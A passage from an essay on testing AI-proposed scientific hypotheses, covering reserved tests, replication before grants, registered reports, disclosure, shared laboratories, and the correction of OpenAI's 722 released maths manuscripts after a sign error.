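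They think better models would not necessarily fix this, because a more convincing model attracts more trust. They don't object to all use of AI in research. Their argument rests on what psychologists know about trust and shared knowledge, and they did not measure how common these illusions are among scientists. The findings of broader publishing are evidence against a strong version of the worry, though researchers could study many topics and still ask the same kind of question about each.

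### Reserving tests for other ideas

One remedy is to reserve some tests for hypotheses that rank too low to be tested otherwise. Suppose the laboratory in the first example reserves four of its 20 tests. The other 16, chosen from the strict screen's list, confirm an average of 3.8 true hypotheses instead of 4.7. If only 5% of the ideas in the reserve are true, the four reserved tests confirm an average of 0.16. The reserve is then worthwhile only if a discovery from it is worth at least about six times as much as an ordinary one. If people choose ideas for the reserve that are true 30% of the time, as often as those on the screened list, the laboratory confirms as many true hypotheses on average as it would without the reserve.

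The choice of what to put in the reserve therefore matters a lot. Drawing proposals at random from the 173 that the strict screen rejected would be a poor use of it, because only two of them are true. It would also be a poor way to check the screen, because thirty such tests would give about 1.8 positive results if the screen works as described and 2.6 if it is no better than chance, a difference far too small to notice. Calibrating a screen on hypotheses with known outcomes costs much less.

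A better reserve would contain ideas that would be very valuable if true, and kinds of ideas that the models rarely produce. Specialists can choose some of these ideas before seeing the AI list, so that it doesn't influence their choices. The reserve should also include null hypotheses, because models seldom propose them.

The simulation in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) gives some idea of when variety helps. It represents a research strategy as a series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a particular animal or recruit particular patients. The value of each choice can depend on several others. Simulated scientists improve their strategies by changing one choice at a time, copying a more successful neighbour or asking an AI, which can advise on only some choices.

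When the AI gave everyone the same advice, the community did better only if the choices it advised on were largely separate from the rest and scientists consulted it in moderation. Otherwise, scientists settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Having the AI pick at random among several good recommendations helped only under the same conditions. Advice tailored to each scientist's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions.

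The result suggests that asking a model for more varied ideas is not enough, though real research problems may not behave like simulated ones. A laboratory may get more from telling the model about its own equipment, samples and failed experiments, because other laboratories can't provide the same information. Fazelpour and colleagues caution that this requires people to write down things they usually don't record.

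### What funders and journals can do

Some safeguards, such as registered reports, require a journal's cooperation. The journal reviews a study's question and methods before anyone collects the data and, if the plan is sound, promises to publish the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, but 96% is hard to explain without unreported failures or flexible analysis. Using registered reports to test AI proposals would bring failures into the literature, where others could count them. Because reviewing a plan takes time, the format suits a clinical trial better than one of 200 cell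 assays.

Requiring a replication before awarding a large grant can save a funder money. Suppose a funder has 20 hypotheses that were randomly selected for testing and have each passed one test, so about nine are true and 11 false. Giving each a £2 million grant costs £40 million, over half of it for false hypotheses. Replicating all 20 first at £50,000 each costs £1 million. About seven true hypotheses and at most one false one then receive grants, bringing the total to about £17 million. The funder loses about two true hypotheses but saves about £23 million. The savings shrink as replication becomes more expensive, and they disappear if a replication costs as much as the project.

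Direct evidence also shows that single laboratory results need repeating. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers and found that the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. People proposed those hypotheses, and there is no obvious reason to expect first results for AI-proposed hypotheses to hold up better.

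Disclosure takes much less effort. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* recommends that people document their use of AI more clearly, for example with "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs that led to the main insight. It gives no evidence that such cards improve decisions. They would help a reviewer judge whether the answer had leaked into the prompt, but a record of only the successful prompt would omit the most useful number, how many proposals failed. Funders could ask for that number on the same form.

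The essay's other main recommendations are that governments pay for scientists to have access to AI agents, make public datasets easier for agents to use, and expand the places where people can test hypotheses. Google sells such agents, so it would benefit directly from the first recommendation, while the public would bear most of the cost of checking the agents' output. That doesn't make the advice wrong, since wide access would also let independent scientists evaluate the agents, and people with nothing to sell agree that testing is the bottleneck.

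Google DeepMind suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space and instrument time for testing hypotheses. The idea is based on the "user facilities" of the US national laboratories, which give outside scientists access to equipment that no single university could afford. The company has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme, is meant to connect the national laboratories with universities and AI companies.

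Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out the experiments, are the more ambitious option. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them, and Britain already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. According to the essay, such laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage, and cells still need time to grow. The funding shows that governments take the problem seriously, but not that more hypotheses get a good test.

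More testing capacity can't replace a good choice of hypotheses either. In the first example, doubling the number of tests to 40 without a screen would raise the average number of confirmed true hypotheses from 0.8 to 1.6. With the strict screen, 20 tests confirmed an average of 4.7, which would take about 119 tests with random selection. Shared facilities have another advantage besides volume, because a laboratory with no stake in a hypothesis can repeat the test under standard conditions and record the failures.

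Funders also have to choose among applications, and well-written ones no longer stand out now that an agent can tailor a proposal to a funder's criteria and recent winners. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Some people suggest giving more weight to an applicant's track record. Google DeepMind warns that such measures could favour established scientists or raise costs, and recommends letting reviewers use agents for more objective tasks such as finding errors. An agent's approval would still be weak evidence that a plan is sound, because AI judges accept many unsound plans.

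The best first steps seem to be disclosing all attempts and replicating findings before awarding large grants. Both address known causes of false findings, and neither requires a new building.

### Correcting claims after release

Some errors will get through, so it matters how quickly people find them and who hears about them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, which readers could not have calculated if OpenAI had published only the successes.

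The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. The company published an explanation of the gap with each withdrawn paper. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), it also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

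Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and 17 corrections of any kind is 2.4%. These figures count only the errors found within three days. That speed is still impressive, and it was possible because anyone with the right training can find errors such as a wrong sign by reading the proof, without equipment or new data.

The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. The proof checker Lean rejects a proof if a sign error breaks the argument, so readers don't have to catch such errors themselves. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says it means. Once they have, other mathematicians can build on the result immediately, so under the labels above it moves almost directly from "proposed" to "ready to build on".

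Even so, checking takes up people's time. If an expert needed 20 hours to read each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about eight years. Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, predicts "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them. A group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in the field had asked for the work, called the mass release a show of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The mathematician Terence Tao reposted the group's statement. A large release influences a field's agenda because somebody has to decide which manuscripts to read first.

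No tool can check a claim about cells or people the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Cory-Wright argues more generally in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no single framework can verify claims in every science. If a drug appears to work because a sample was contaminated, readers can't see the flaw in the text, and another laboratory may need months to find it. Meanwhile, other researchers plan their work around the claim. In May 2025, a paper in a Springer Nature journal reported that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. It had been cited hundreds of times by the time the publisher retracted it over unreliable findings, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

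Claims in preprints, which authors post before peer review, may be retracted sooner than those in journal articles. Science Chronicle (2025) cites a study of Covid-19 research in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. These medians exclude flawed papers that have not been retracted, but they suggest that posting early, where readers can comment in public, need not slow correction.

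Retraction also doesn't remove a claim from a model's training data. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer systems that search the web may do better. But a system that proposes hypotheses from the literature could use a retracted result as a premise, and the person reading the proposal would see what looks like a sound reference.

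The sign error shows why laboratories and funders should record what each hypothesis depends on. OpenAI could withdraw the two dependent manuscripts within a day because it knew which construction they relied on. A funder with a similar record for its grants could find every project that depends on a retracted paper or a result that failed to replicate, and tell those teams before they run the next experiment.
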